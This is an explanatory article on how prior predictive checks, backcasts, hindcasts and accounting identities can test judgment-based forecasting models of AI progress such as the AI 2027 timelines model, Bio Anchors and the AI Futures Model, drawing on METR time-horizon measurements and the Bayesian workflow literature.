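# Prior predictive checks for AI forecasting models built on judgment

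## AI forecasts computed from judged inputs

A prior predictive check tests a forecasting model that has not been fitted to data. The tester draws inputs at random from the ranges the model's builder gave, calculates what they imply for measurable quantities, and compares the results with recorded values. Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) come from models of this kind, in which a person chooses growth rates and thresholds, largely by judgment, and a computer uses them to calculate a date.

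One such forecast appeared in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two methods starts from the length of task that AI could then complete fairly reliably, which was 15 minutes of human work. It also requires estimates of how quickly that length doubles and how long it must become for a system to be a superhuman coder. They estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9. A program draws a value from each input's range, computes a date, and repeats this thousands of times. With Jurkovic's inputs, the dates had a median of 2027 and mostly fell between 2025 and 2033.

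### How a range becomes a spread of dates

An input is a number that the forecaster supplies to the model; statisticians call it a parameter. The doubling time is a judged input, meaning that data informed it but no statistical procedure produced it. Lifland and Jurkovic had a trend of 7 months for 2019 to 2025, a faster one of 3.5 months from 2024 onward that rested on few data points, and one of 2.5 months on a separate coding benchmark. They weighed these and settled on 4.5 months.

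The range around it is an 80% interval. The forecasters think there is an 80% chance that the true value lies inside the range, a 10% chance that it lies below and a 10% chance that it lies above. A program cannot draw values from two endpoints alone, so it needs a full probability distribution. A prior is a distribution that represents what the forecaster believes about an input before anyone fits the model to data. Most statistical analyses then use the data to revise the prior, but these AI forecasts skip that step and are computed directly from the prior.

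Lifland and Jurkovic mostly use lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. The shape suits waiting times and growth factors, since it never goes below zero and it makes being too high by a factor of two as likely as being too low by a factor of two. If the 80% interval runs from *a* to *b*, then:

- median = √(*a* × *b*), the geometric mean of the two ends
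- standard deviation of the natural logarithm = ln(*b*/*a*) ÷ 2.56

For 2.5 and 9 months, the median is 4.7 months, close to the stated 4.5, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The choice of curve also determines the tails, which the forecasters did not specify. One draw in a hundred has a doubling time below 1.5 months, which means that task lengths grow more than 250-fold in a year. Another one in a hundred has a doubling time above 15 months.

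A draw is one random set of values for all the inputs, together with the model run that follows from it. Making many draws and collecting the results is a Monte Carlo simulation. A stripped-down version of the coder forecast shows the steps. It keeps two uncertain inputs, the doubling time and the task length that a superhuman coder requires, for which Jurkovic gave an 80% interval of 16 to 4,000 working hours. Within each draw the doubling time stays constant, so:

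months until arrival = doubling time × log₂(required length ÷ 15 minutes)

Here are three possible draws, with values that make the doublings come out whole and a start in March 2025.

| Doubling time | Required task length | Doublings | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64 hours | 8 | 24 | March 2027 |
| 5 months | 256 hours | 10 | 50 | May 2029 |
| 8 months | 1,024 hours | 12 | 96 | March 2033 |

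If the program draws the two inputs independently, the median over many draws is about 46 months, or roughly the start of 2029, and 80% of the draws fall between late 2026 and early 2033. These figures illustrate the method and are not Lifland and Jurkovic's own. Their program also allows for AI speeding up its own development, and Jurkovic's version gives a 40% chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Both make the forecast dates earlier. Running more draws makes the histogram smoother but provides no new information about doubling times.

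### Effective compute and time horizons

Two measures of AI progress turn up in nearly all of these models. The first begins with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a system. An outsider can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the weeks they ran. But better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and the raw count misses that. The definition in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, is:

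effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency gain

If new methods need only a tenth as many operations to reach a given ability, a training run of 10²⁶ operations is equivalent to one of 10²⁷ operations with the older methods.

The efficiency gain is much harder to estimate than the operations. The estimates that Epoch AI collected range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The essay's author offers a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and admits that it might change from day to day. The guess looks reasonable as a judged input, and a lognormal prior fits it well because the geometric mean of 2 and 50 is exactly 10. But compounding widens the interval greatly. Over three years at a constant rate, the low end multiplies effective compute by 8 and the high end by 125,000, even with no added chips.

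A single multiplier is also a simplification, because the efficiency gain can depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the gain of a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design was 6.3× for runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26× for runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Saying that two systems have "the same ability" also requires choosing a test of ability, as the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, points out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

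The second measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and sets the length of most tasks as the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

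In episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, METR's David Rein gave examples of how long tasks take people. Choosing which of a few files probably holds a password takes a person seconds. Writing a short script to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled internals takes a machine learning engineer about eight hours. When Rein spoke, in September 2025, the 50% horizon was about two hours and had doubled roughly every seven months for five or six years.

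Agents usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI works alone for two hours. It also does not mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The estimates changed when METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), though most of the new values were within the old error ranges.

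The measure is also unreliable above 16 hours with METR's current tasks, according to a warning METR added in May 2026. Jurkovic's interval for what a superhuman coder requires starts at 16 hours, and Lifland's runs from one month to 1,200 years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a threshold whose estimated range is nearly all beyond what METR can now measure reliably.

### Five models

The oldest relevant model is Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy announced in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Its main input is a probability distribution for the compute needed to train a "transformative" AI with 2020 methods. Cotra based this distribution on six ways of comparing such training with the human brain. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists the other inputs as trends in algorithmic efficiency, computing prices and willingness to spend. *XPT forecasts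 on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes the output as the probability, for each year, that the necessary compute is attainable.

Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model (2023) estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. One central input is how much more effective compute the second kind of AI needs than the first. Davidson's best guess in Open Philanthropy's published summary is 10,000 times as much, and the model's median estimate is three years. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* sketches the feedback loops that connect the input to the estimate. Better AI automates more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up hardware research, which leads to better AI.

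*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, puts similar loops inside a model of the whole economy. The user sets inputs such as the compute required for full automation, the returns to research and the cost of expanding chip capacity quickly. An imaginary planner then chooses investment to maximize the present value of consumption, and the model produces paths for automation, economic output and investment. GATE therefore calculates spending on AI, which Bio Anchors takes as an input.

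Lifland and Jurkovic's AI 2027 timelines model (April 2025) forecasts the date of the superhuman coder by two methods. The first is the method described above. The second starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on a set of AI research tasks, then adds an estimated number of months for each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. The model's program draws the gaps with a positive correlation, on the reasoning that if one proves hard, the others probably will too.

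In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced it with the AI Futures Model. The model takes trends in compute and research labor, along with a time horizon that sets how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" needs, and produces dates for that milestone and for later ones up to superintelligence. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing its human software engineers. The August 2026 update added other ways to set the compute requirement and a version simple enough to calculate by hand. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI now makes coding 2 times as fast, that the amount by which this multiplier exceeds 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a multiplier of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

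### What the inputs imply together

Nobody can score these outputs yet because the forecast events have not happened. The forecasts also keep changing. Three months after the AI Futures Model came out, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Model builders acknowledge that many of their inputs have little evidence behind them. Cotra warned in 2020 that many of hers "aren't pinned down well". Epoch AI writes in *GATE* that there is "very limited empirical evidence" for many of the key inputs. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer to their forecast saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment, which they consider unavoidable. The forecasters who built the AI Futures Model say that only some of its inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive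 guesses.

That leaves readers to inspect the inputs one by one, and each tends to look fine. A doubling time between 2.5 and 9 months, for example, was plausible enough in early 2025. But inputs that determine a future date usually also determine a good deal about the present and the past. In the stripped-down coder model, the starting horizon of 15 minutes and the range for the doubling time together imply an 80% time horizon for March 2026 of between 38 minutes and 7 hours, with a median of about an hour and a half. Anyone can compare this with the 80% horizons that METR publishes. In Bio Anchors, spending divided by the price of computation gives the size of the largest affordable training run in every year, including years that have since passed.

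Some outputs are hard to check directly. Davidson remarks in *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) that most of the quantities it uses to describe AI's overall abilities are not straightforward to measure, so a test has to use the ones that are, such as money and chips.

Comparisons of this sort have mostly come late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports a finding that Cotra and Davidson both underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute. The AI Futures Project found a mismatch sooner, when its model's inputs were less than three months old. In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold speedup due to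 AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large in November 2026, and they could have read that probability from the model since August.

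## What a prior predictive check is

Statisticians have a general method for calculating probabilities like the one the AI Futures Project read from its model. They work out what data a model would generate before fitting it, then look at where the real data fall.

The method needs a prior for every input and an observation model, the part of a model that describes how measured data scatter around the true quantity. Together they determine how probable each possible dataset is:

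p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

θ (theta) stands for a full set of input values, and y for a dataset. The prior is p(θ), and p(y | θ) is the probability of the dataset if the inputs have those values. The integral multiplies this probability by the prior probability of the inputs, then adds up the results over all possible sets of inputs. The total, p(y), is the prior predictive distribution.

The calculation can be done by hand for a bag of three dice, an example from Richard Artner's letter to the statistician Andrew Gelman, which appears in Gelman's *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference* (2024). One die has a 1 on a single face, another has it on two faces and the third has it on three. Someone picks a die without looking and rolls it. The chance of a 1 is the average of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which is 1/3. If they roll the same die twice, the chance of two 1s is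 the average of 1/36, 4/36 and 9/36, or about 13%. Multiplying 1/3 by 1/3 gives only 11%, because it ignores that both rolls use the same die. Similarly, if a model of AI progress assumes a constant growth rate, a simulated history with a fast rate must keep that rate in every year.

As Artner worried, the prior predictive distribution can look quite unlike the behavior of whichever die is in use. But it describes what a person knows before seeing a roll, which is what a test of judged inputs should examine.

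### The procedure

For most models nobody can do the sum exactly, so a computer approximates it by simulation. The steps below follow Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth (2019), in *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science*:

1. Draw a value for every input from the priors.
2. Use those values and the observation model to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one.
3. Reduce the simulated dataset to a statistic, such as its average.
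4. Repeat many times, and compare the collected statistics with something known.

Their smallest example has two inputs. The program draws a mean from a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, then draws a standard deviation evenly from the range 1 to 2. It then draws one data point from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation. Over 100,000 rounds, the data points have a standard deviation of about 1.8, because the uncertainty about the mean adds to the scatter around it. A tester who skipped step 2 and looked only at the means would get a standard deviation of 1, and might wrongly decide that the model allows too little variation.

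A test statistic can be any number calculated from a dataset, such as the largest value or the growth from the first year to the last. Schad and colleagues call the choice of statistic "more an art than a science" and suggest that critics turn their objections into statistics. Someone who suspects that an AI forecast implies absurd budgets could record the highest yearly spending in each draw.

Step 4 does not specify what the tester compares the statistics with. Some statisticians use expert knowledge, before they look at any data, while others use the recorded data. Both call the result a prior predictive check, though the two comparisons test different things.

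### Comparing simulations with expert knowledge

The main example in Schad and colleagues is an experiment in which 37 people read Chinese sentences by pressing a key to reveal each word. Reading times below 50 milliseconds or above 2,000 are possible but implausible, so a sensible model should produce few of them.

They begin with priors like those used in some reading studies. The logarithm of the typical reading time, in milliseconds, follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. One standard deviation above the center is 22 seconds and two is 135 hours, so the prior is a less modest admission of ignorance than it looks. Most of the simulated reading times came out close to zero or above 2,000 milliseconds. The prior for the typical time is enough to explain this, since it puts about 65% of draws below 50 milliseconds, 22% above 2,000, and only 12% in between.

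Schad and colleagues then moved the center to 6, which corresponds to 403 milliseconds, and cut the standard deviation to 0.6. With that prior, the typical time falls between the thresholds in more than 99% of draws. They also had to narrow the prior for the difference between two types of sentence, because the size of that difference in milliseconds depends on the typical time. A value of 1 means a difference of 949 milliseconds if the typical time is 403 milliseconds, and 2,578 milliseconds if it is 1,097.

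This requires only a rough idea of how fast people read, not data from the experiment. Schad and colleagues credit the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed a "device of imaginary results" in 1950.

The best-known modern demonstration is in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (Gabry, Simpson and colleagues, 2017), which models concentrations of fine particles around the world using satellite estimates calibrated with ground monitors. The model relates the logarithm of the ground measurement to the logarithm of the satellite estimate by a straight line, which can differ between regions. A common "vague" choice is a normal prior, N(0, 100), for both the intercept and the slope. Even if the 100 is a variance, so the standard deviation is 10, a slope one standard deviation above zero means that doubling the satellite estimate multiplies ground-level pollution by about 1,000.

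The datasets Gabry and colleagues simulated from the vague priors were impossible. They knew that the satellite estimates were roughly right, which means an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1, so they switched to N(0, 1) for the intercept and N(1, 1) for the slope. The simulations became far more plausible, and they accepted that some still contained concentrations above 22,000 micrograms per cubic meter. They call priors weakly informative if the simulated data include extreme but plausible datasets and exclude completely implausible ones, so a prior that reproduced only familiar data would be too narrow.

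Vague priors cause trouble even in very simple models. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a guide for users of the statistical programming language Stan, applies a widely recommended "uninformative" prior to the scoring rates of soccer teams. In 19 of the first 20 simulated matches, the winning margin was more than 100 goals.

This comparison leaves out the data to avoid using them twice. A statistician who adjusts the priors until they match the data, and then fits the model to the same data, will end up overconfident. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, list prior predictive checking among the steps to take before fitting a model, and point out that it lets people refine the model without this double use.

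### Comparing simulations with recorded data

The statistician George Box gave the comparison with recorded data its standard form. *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) divides a model into a predictive part, for criticizing it, and a posterior part, for estimating its inputs. The posterior is the probability distribution for the inputs after the prior is updated with the data. It is calculated on the assumption that the model is correct, so according to Box in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982), it can supply no information about whether the model is adequate. The prior predictive distribution does provide that information, and it can be calculated before the data arrive.

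Box illustrates this with an experiment of 10 trials, each of which succeeds or fails. The prior for the success rate has a mean of 0.2 and carries about as much weight as 20 earlier trials. Applying the formula gives these probabilities:

| Successes in 10 trials | Prior predictive probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 26.1% |
| 2 | 24.5% |
| 3 | 17.0% |
| 4 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 4.3% |
| 6 or more | 2.2% |

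Suppose the experiment produces 3 successes. Box's measure of surprise is the total probability of all outcomes that are no more probable than the observed one. In this case, those outcomes are 0 successes and 3 or more successes. Their total probability is 49%, so the result is unremarkable. With 8 successes, the total would be 0.13%, which would mean that either something very unlikely had happened or the prior or some other part of the model was wrong.

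A total like this is a tail probability. When the tester has reduced the data to a single statistic, a simpler version will do:

tail probability = share of draws in which the simulated statistic is at least as large as the recorded one

A value near 0 means that almost every draw falls short of the record, and a value near 1 means that almost every draw reaches or exceeds it, so either is a warning. The AI Futures Project's figure of less than 4% is a tail probability of this kind, and its statistic is the speedup due to AI. The number of draws limits the precision. With 1,000 draws, a tail probability of 4% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

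One overall probability does not show which part of a model conflicts with the data. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, use a separate statistic for each suspected fault. They first check patterns in the scatter of the data, which do not depend on the prior, then the size of the scatter, and then the average. In their numerical example, the prior for the average is centered on 2 with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Ten measurements average 4.2, which is unremarkable because it is only about one standard deviation from the center. The variance of the measurements is 1.8 times the value in the prior, which is also unremarkable for so few data points. Bailey and Box find no sign of a problem with the prior.

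The tail probability is defined only if the prior is a probability distribution. Many statisticians prefer "noninformative" priors that spread belief evenly over an infinite range. Bayarri and Berger (2000) explain that these priors can't be used for the calculation, because an infinite total can't be scaled to 100%. Forecasters who give an 80% interval and a probability curve for each input avoid this problem.

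There is no reason to expect the observed record to sit in the middle of the simulations. Stan's guide notes that priors could match the data as closely as a fitted model does only if the modeler guessed the posterior in advance.

### Inputs that look harmless one at a time

In the reading experiment, an expert who understood logarithms might have caught the worst prior by inspecting it, but inspection fails when the problem comes from how the priors combine. Gelman and colleagues show this with logistic regression, a model that adds up the effects of several characteristics and converts the sum into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They gave every effect the same prior, a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An effect of 1 raises a probability from 50% to 73%, which is not extreme.

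They then simulated 1,000 datasets of 100 data points each and recorded the share of "yes" outcomes in each dataset. With 2 characteristics, the shares were spread widely between 0 and 1. With 15, they clustered near 0 and 1. The typical simulated dataset was therefore nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no", which nobody had chosen as a belief.

This happens because independent uncertainties accumulate. For a person who has all the characteristics, the standard deviation of the sum is the square root of the number of characteristics. The table shows what a sum one standard deviation above zero implies.

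| Characteristics | Standard deviation of the sum | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 15 | 3.9 | 98% |

The prior for each effect would have to be much tighter with 15 effects than with 2 to keep the predictions moderate. So whether a standard deviation of 1 is reasonable depends on how many other inputs the model has.

AI forecasts that multiply growth factors have the same property, because multiplying numbers adds their logarithms. A forecaster who considers each factor separately does not see how wide the interval for their product is. If three independent factors have lognormal priors, and the top of each factor's 80% interval is 10 times the bottom, then the top of the 80% interval for their product is about 54 times the bottom. If the three factors always rise and fall together, the ratio is 1,000.

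### How it differs from similar checks

People easily confuse a prior predictive check with several other tests that also involve running a model many times or comparing it with data.

| Check | What the tester does | What it can reveal that the others miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prior predictive check | Simulates data from the priors and compares them with knowledge or the record | Inputs that seem reasonable separately but together imply implausible data |
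| Prior pushforward check | Calculates quantities from the drawn inputs without simulating measurements | Absurd values of an underlying quantity that measurement scatter would blur |
| Posterior predictive check | Fits the model, then simulates data from the fitted inputs | Features of the data that the model cannot reproduce even after fitting |
| Sensitivity analysis | Changes the inputs and recalculates the forecast | The inputs that matter most to the answer |
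| Backtest | Compares forecasts that people made in the past with what happened next | Mistakes that forecasters make when they cannot know the outcome |

The prior predictive check is most similar to the posterior predictive check. Gelman's reply to Artner pictures a model as a building full of rooms, with urns of data in each room. The statistician runs a prior predictive simulation by entering the building anew and picking a room and an urn at random. In a posterior predictive simulation, the statistician stays in a room that the real data have already indicated.

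Stan's guide gives an example of a fault that calls for a posterior predictive check. The data are counts with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. The model is a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation always equals the square root of its mean, here about 2.2. After fitting, the simulated datasets match the mean well, with a tail probability of 0.49, but none is as spread out as the real data. Changing the prior cannot fix this, because any Poisson distribution with the right mean has too little spread.

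Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) argue that any meaningful Bayesian analysis should at least check whether the model gives a reasonable summary of the data. Many Bayesians prefer to do this after fitting. One reason, Bayarri and Berger explain, is that a poor prior can make an excellent model look wrong, which is a problem if the goal is to test the model's structure. But when an AI forecast is computed directly from inputs set by judgment, the prior is much of what needs testing, and there is no fitted model to check instead.

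Sensitivity analysis is more common in AI forecasting, but it cannot replace a comparison with data. In the stripped-down coder model, halving the doubling time halves the wait for a superhuman coder. That is useful to know, but it holds whether or not the doubling time fits the record. A backtest does compare forecasts with the record, but only after the forecast dates have passed.

The pushforward check differs from a prior predictive check only in leaving out the observation model. In the logistic regression, it would use the probabilities themselves instead of simulated yes-or-no outcomes. The difference matters most when measurements are noisy or when the collection method limits what can be recorded.

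### Priors and the design of the measurement

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) argued in *The prior can often only be understood* that a prior often makes sense only alongside the likelihood, the function that gives the probability of the recorded data for each value of the inputs. Kennedy, Simpson and Gelman soon found, in *The experiment is just as important as the likelihood*, that even the likelihood was not enough to make sense of a prior. They examined a published model of a psychology experiment on risk taking, in which a participant pumps up a balloon. Each pump raises the reward but may burst the balloon, which ends the trial. The chance of bursting was 10%, 15% or 20% per pump, depending on the trial. The participant can stop at any point and take the money. The model has two inputs that describe the participant's behavior, each with a prior spread evenly from 0 to 10.

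When Kennedy and colleagues simulated from these priors, the average number of pumps ran as high as 200. In the real data it never went above 10. Simpson's *Against Arianism 3* (2019) recounts that narrowing the priors produced more sensible simulations but made very little difference to the conclusions from the real data. Kennedy found this odd enough to look closer.

The published model, rather than the priors, caused the problem, because it describes only the participant's choices and leaves out the bursting. This omission does not affect estimates of the two inputs, since the chance of bursting is known and does not depend on them. In a simulation, however, it lets participants keep pumping balloons that would have burst long before. At a 10% chance per pump, only about one balloon in 200 survives 50 pumps. Once Kennedy and colleagues added the bursting, the original wide priors gave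 reasonable numbers of pumps.

The same issue arises in simple experiments. Suppose a researcher reports 3 successes in 10 trials. The plan may have been to run 10 trials or to continue until the third success. The estimated success rate is the same under both plans, because the likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. The simulated datasets differ, because the number of successes varies under the first plan and the number of trials varies under the second. A tester who does not know the plan cannot simulate the data correctly. Gelman uses this pair of plans to show why model checking needs more than the likelihood.

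Published measurements of AI depend on such rules too. If an AI's true time horizon is 100 hours, it is well beyond METR's 16-hour limit, so the published figure could be far from 100. Comparing a forecasting model's raw draws with those published values would risk repeating the mistake with the balloons. Most AI forecasting models don't describe how the measurements arise, so the tester has to supply that description.

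## Getting past data out of a model that only looks forward

To simulate measurements, a tester needs the forecasting model to produce a quantity that somebody has measured. Forecasts built on judgment usually start from the present and end at a milestone such as the superhuman coder, so their main output is a future date, which can't be checked against historical records. But the programs also calculate intermediate quantities, including task lengths, computing power and budgets. A tester can extend these into the past by running the equations backward or by restarting them in an earlier year. The tester can also multiply growth rates that must agree in any year, or record the model's values for the next few months and wait for measurements to compare them with.

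### Running the equations backward

A backcast begins at the model's own starting date and goes back in time. If the doubling time is constant, one formula is enough:

past value = starting value ÷ 2^(months back ÷ doubling time in months)

Suppose a model starts with a time horizon of 10 hours in January 2026 and a doubling time of 4 months. January 2024 is six doublings earlier, so the model implies a horizon of about 9 minutes then. Repeating this for every doubling time drawn from the prior gives a spread of horizons for 2024, which the tester can compare with METR's measurements.

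In models with feedback, the growth rate depends on how capable AI already is, so the tester steps backward a month at a time and recalculates the rate at each step. Any speedup that AI gives to its own development should shrink to zero as the tester goes back. If growth is superexponential, the doubling time lengthens with each step back. A model like GATE, in which an imaginary planner chooses today's investment by looking ahead, is easier to restart in an earlier year than to reverse.

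A backcast can test only the inputs that affect the model's output for past dates. In the stripped-down coder model, it can test the doubling time but not the task length that a superhuman coder requires. If Jurkovic's range of 16 to 4,000 hours for that length were badly chosen, no backcast would reveal it.

### Whether the past followed the same rules

The argument for backcasting is that a model's starting date is just the month in which somebody finished the model, and AI progress didn't start working differently that month. If an equation describes how computing power and research turn into ability, it should describe 2022 about as well as 2027.

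Some trends are long enough for a backcast. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts growth in training compute at 4.4× a year since 2010. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a backcast in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the time horizon. They found that the trend for 2023 to 2025, leaving out a set of short tasks they had written for the study, matched the trend since 2019.

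The objection is that the rules can change. In 2024 developers scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, and began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. Across three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models performed best. They showed a one-off jump for reasoning models and roughly two to three times faster progress among them.

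A change like that can make a long backcast very inaccurate. On its enlarged set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 197 days for the whole series and 131 days since 2023. Running the faster rate back seven years gives a starting horizon about 90 times shorter than the slower rate does. A forecaster who used the recent rate would get 2019 badly wrong, but that error would be little evidence about whether the rate is right for 2027.

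A second change may already have happened. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence. Outsiders can do little to settle the cause because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

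The objection is sound for long backcasts, but a forecaster who dates the current rules to 2024 has only about two years of data to test them on. That forecaster also accepts that the rules can change, so a forecast that runs into the 2030s should allow for another change, possibly a slowdown. The stripped-down coder model does not allow for one, since it keeps one doubling time throughout each draw.

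The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives an AI five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Someone forecasting coding ability therefore has better grounds for assuming a break in 2024 than someone forecasting all cognitive work.

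A reasonable compromise is to backcast as far as the break and report the earlier years separately. The evidence for the break should come from something other than the model's poor fit to those years, or a forecaster could excuse any failed backcast by claiming there was a break.

A good fit may not be strong evidence for a model either. METR found that an exponential curve matched its data for 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the measurements don't determine the shape of the growth curve. If so, two models could pass the same backcast and still give different forecasts for the 2030s.

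### Restarting in an earlier year

A hindcast runs the model forward from an earlier date, using only what was known then. The tester replaces the starting values with those of, say, 2022 and sets the priors to what a forecaster could have believed that year. Setting the priors is harder, because the tester knows what happened next.

For example, GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a 50% time horizon of about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). If the horizon doubles every 7 months, it reaches about 70 minutes by August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 137 minutes. However, this example uses hindsight, because METR didn't publish the seven-month trend until March 2025 and a forecaster in 2023 couldn't have looked it up.

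*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of notable AI models trained with more than a given amount of compute, and includes a hindcast, which Epoch AI calls a backtest. Using data up to 2022, the method missed the 2024 counts by an average of 5 models across four high thresholds. Using data up to 2019, it missed by an average of 8.5.

Those errors are fairly small, which supports extrapolating compute, but the hindcast did not test the judgment-based inputs for spending. The forecast calculates future compute from spending, hardware and the length of training runs, whereas the hindcast extended the average trend in compute directly.

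A model can also do well from a single starting year by luck. In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the first few data points, predicted the later ones, then added one observation to the fit and repeated this. A tester can do the same with a judgment-based model, as long as someone writes down plausible priors for every starting year.

### Growth rates that have to multiply

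An accounting identity is a relationship that holds by definition. The most useful one for AI forecasts is:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in run length

Spending is the purchase cost of the computing cluster, price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware provides, and run length is how long the training lasts. If spending doubles in a year, price-performance grows by a factor of 1.4, and run length grows by a factor of 1.1, then compute grows by a factor of 3.1. A forecaster who supplied those three rates and also assumed that compute grows fivefold would have contradicted themselves. The tester can detect this by multiplying the three rates, without running the model.

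The identity works only if the sources define its terms the same way it does. Some sources give the cost of a single training run, with hardware charged by time used. That cost already rises with run length, so multiplying by run length again would count it twice. The identity also assumes that developers use a constant share of their chips' peak speed and keep storing numbers in the same format. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, so a tester who ignores the switch will be off by a factor of up to two.

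The growth rates also have limits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year. On that trend, the largest runs would last a full year by around 2029, and Epoch AI considers much longer runs unlikely under current conditions. A prior that continues this trend through the 2030s would be implausible, regardless of what it implied about the past.

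Some models produce compute but nothing about ability. A tester can bridge the gap with a theory, though the check then covers the theory as well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive this relationship:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. One test of part of the theory used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each containing systems of different sizes trained by the same methods. Within a family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with some leveling off at the top.

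The derivation assumes that computing power for experiments limits algorithmic progress and that researchers' labor does not. Many of the forecasts that need checking assume the opposite, because in them AI researchers speed up AI research. Applying the derivation to such a model would mix two incompatible theories.

### Values that will soon be known

The simplest way to get an observable is to record what the model implies for the next few months. This has to be done before the measurements are made, and the measurement method has to stay the same.

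In January 2026, when the best measured 50% time horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By early March, a newer system, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged that the prediction already looked much too conservative. The 95% interval for the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was a weaker test of the prediction than it would seem from the 12-hour figure alone.

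The next large update came in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that that update put systems such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the result is right at Cotra's 80th percentile. METR had added much longer tasks by then, so the prediction and the result refer to slightly different tests.

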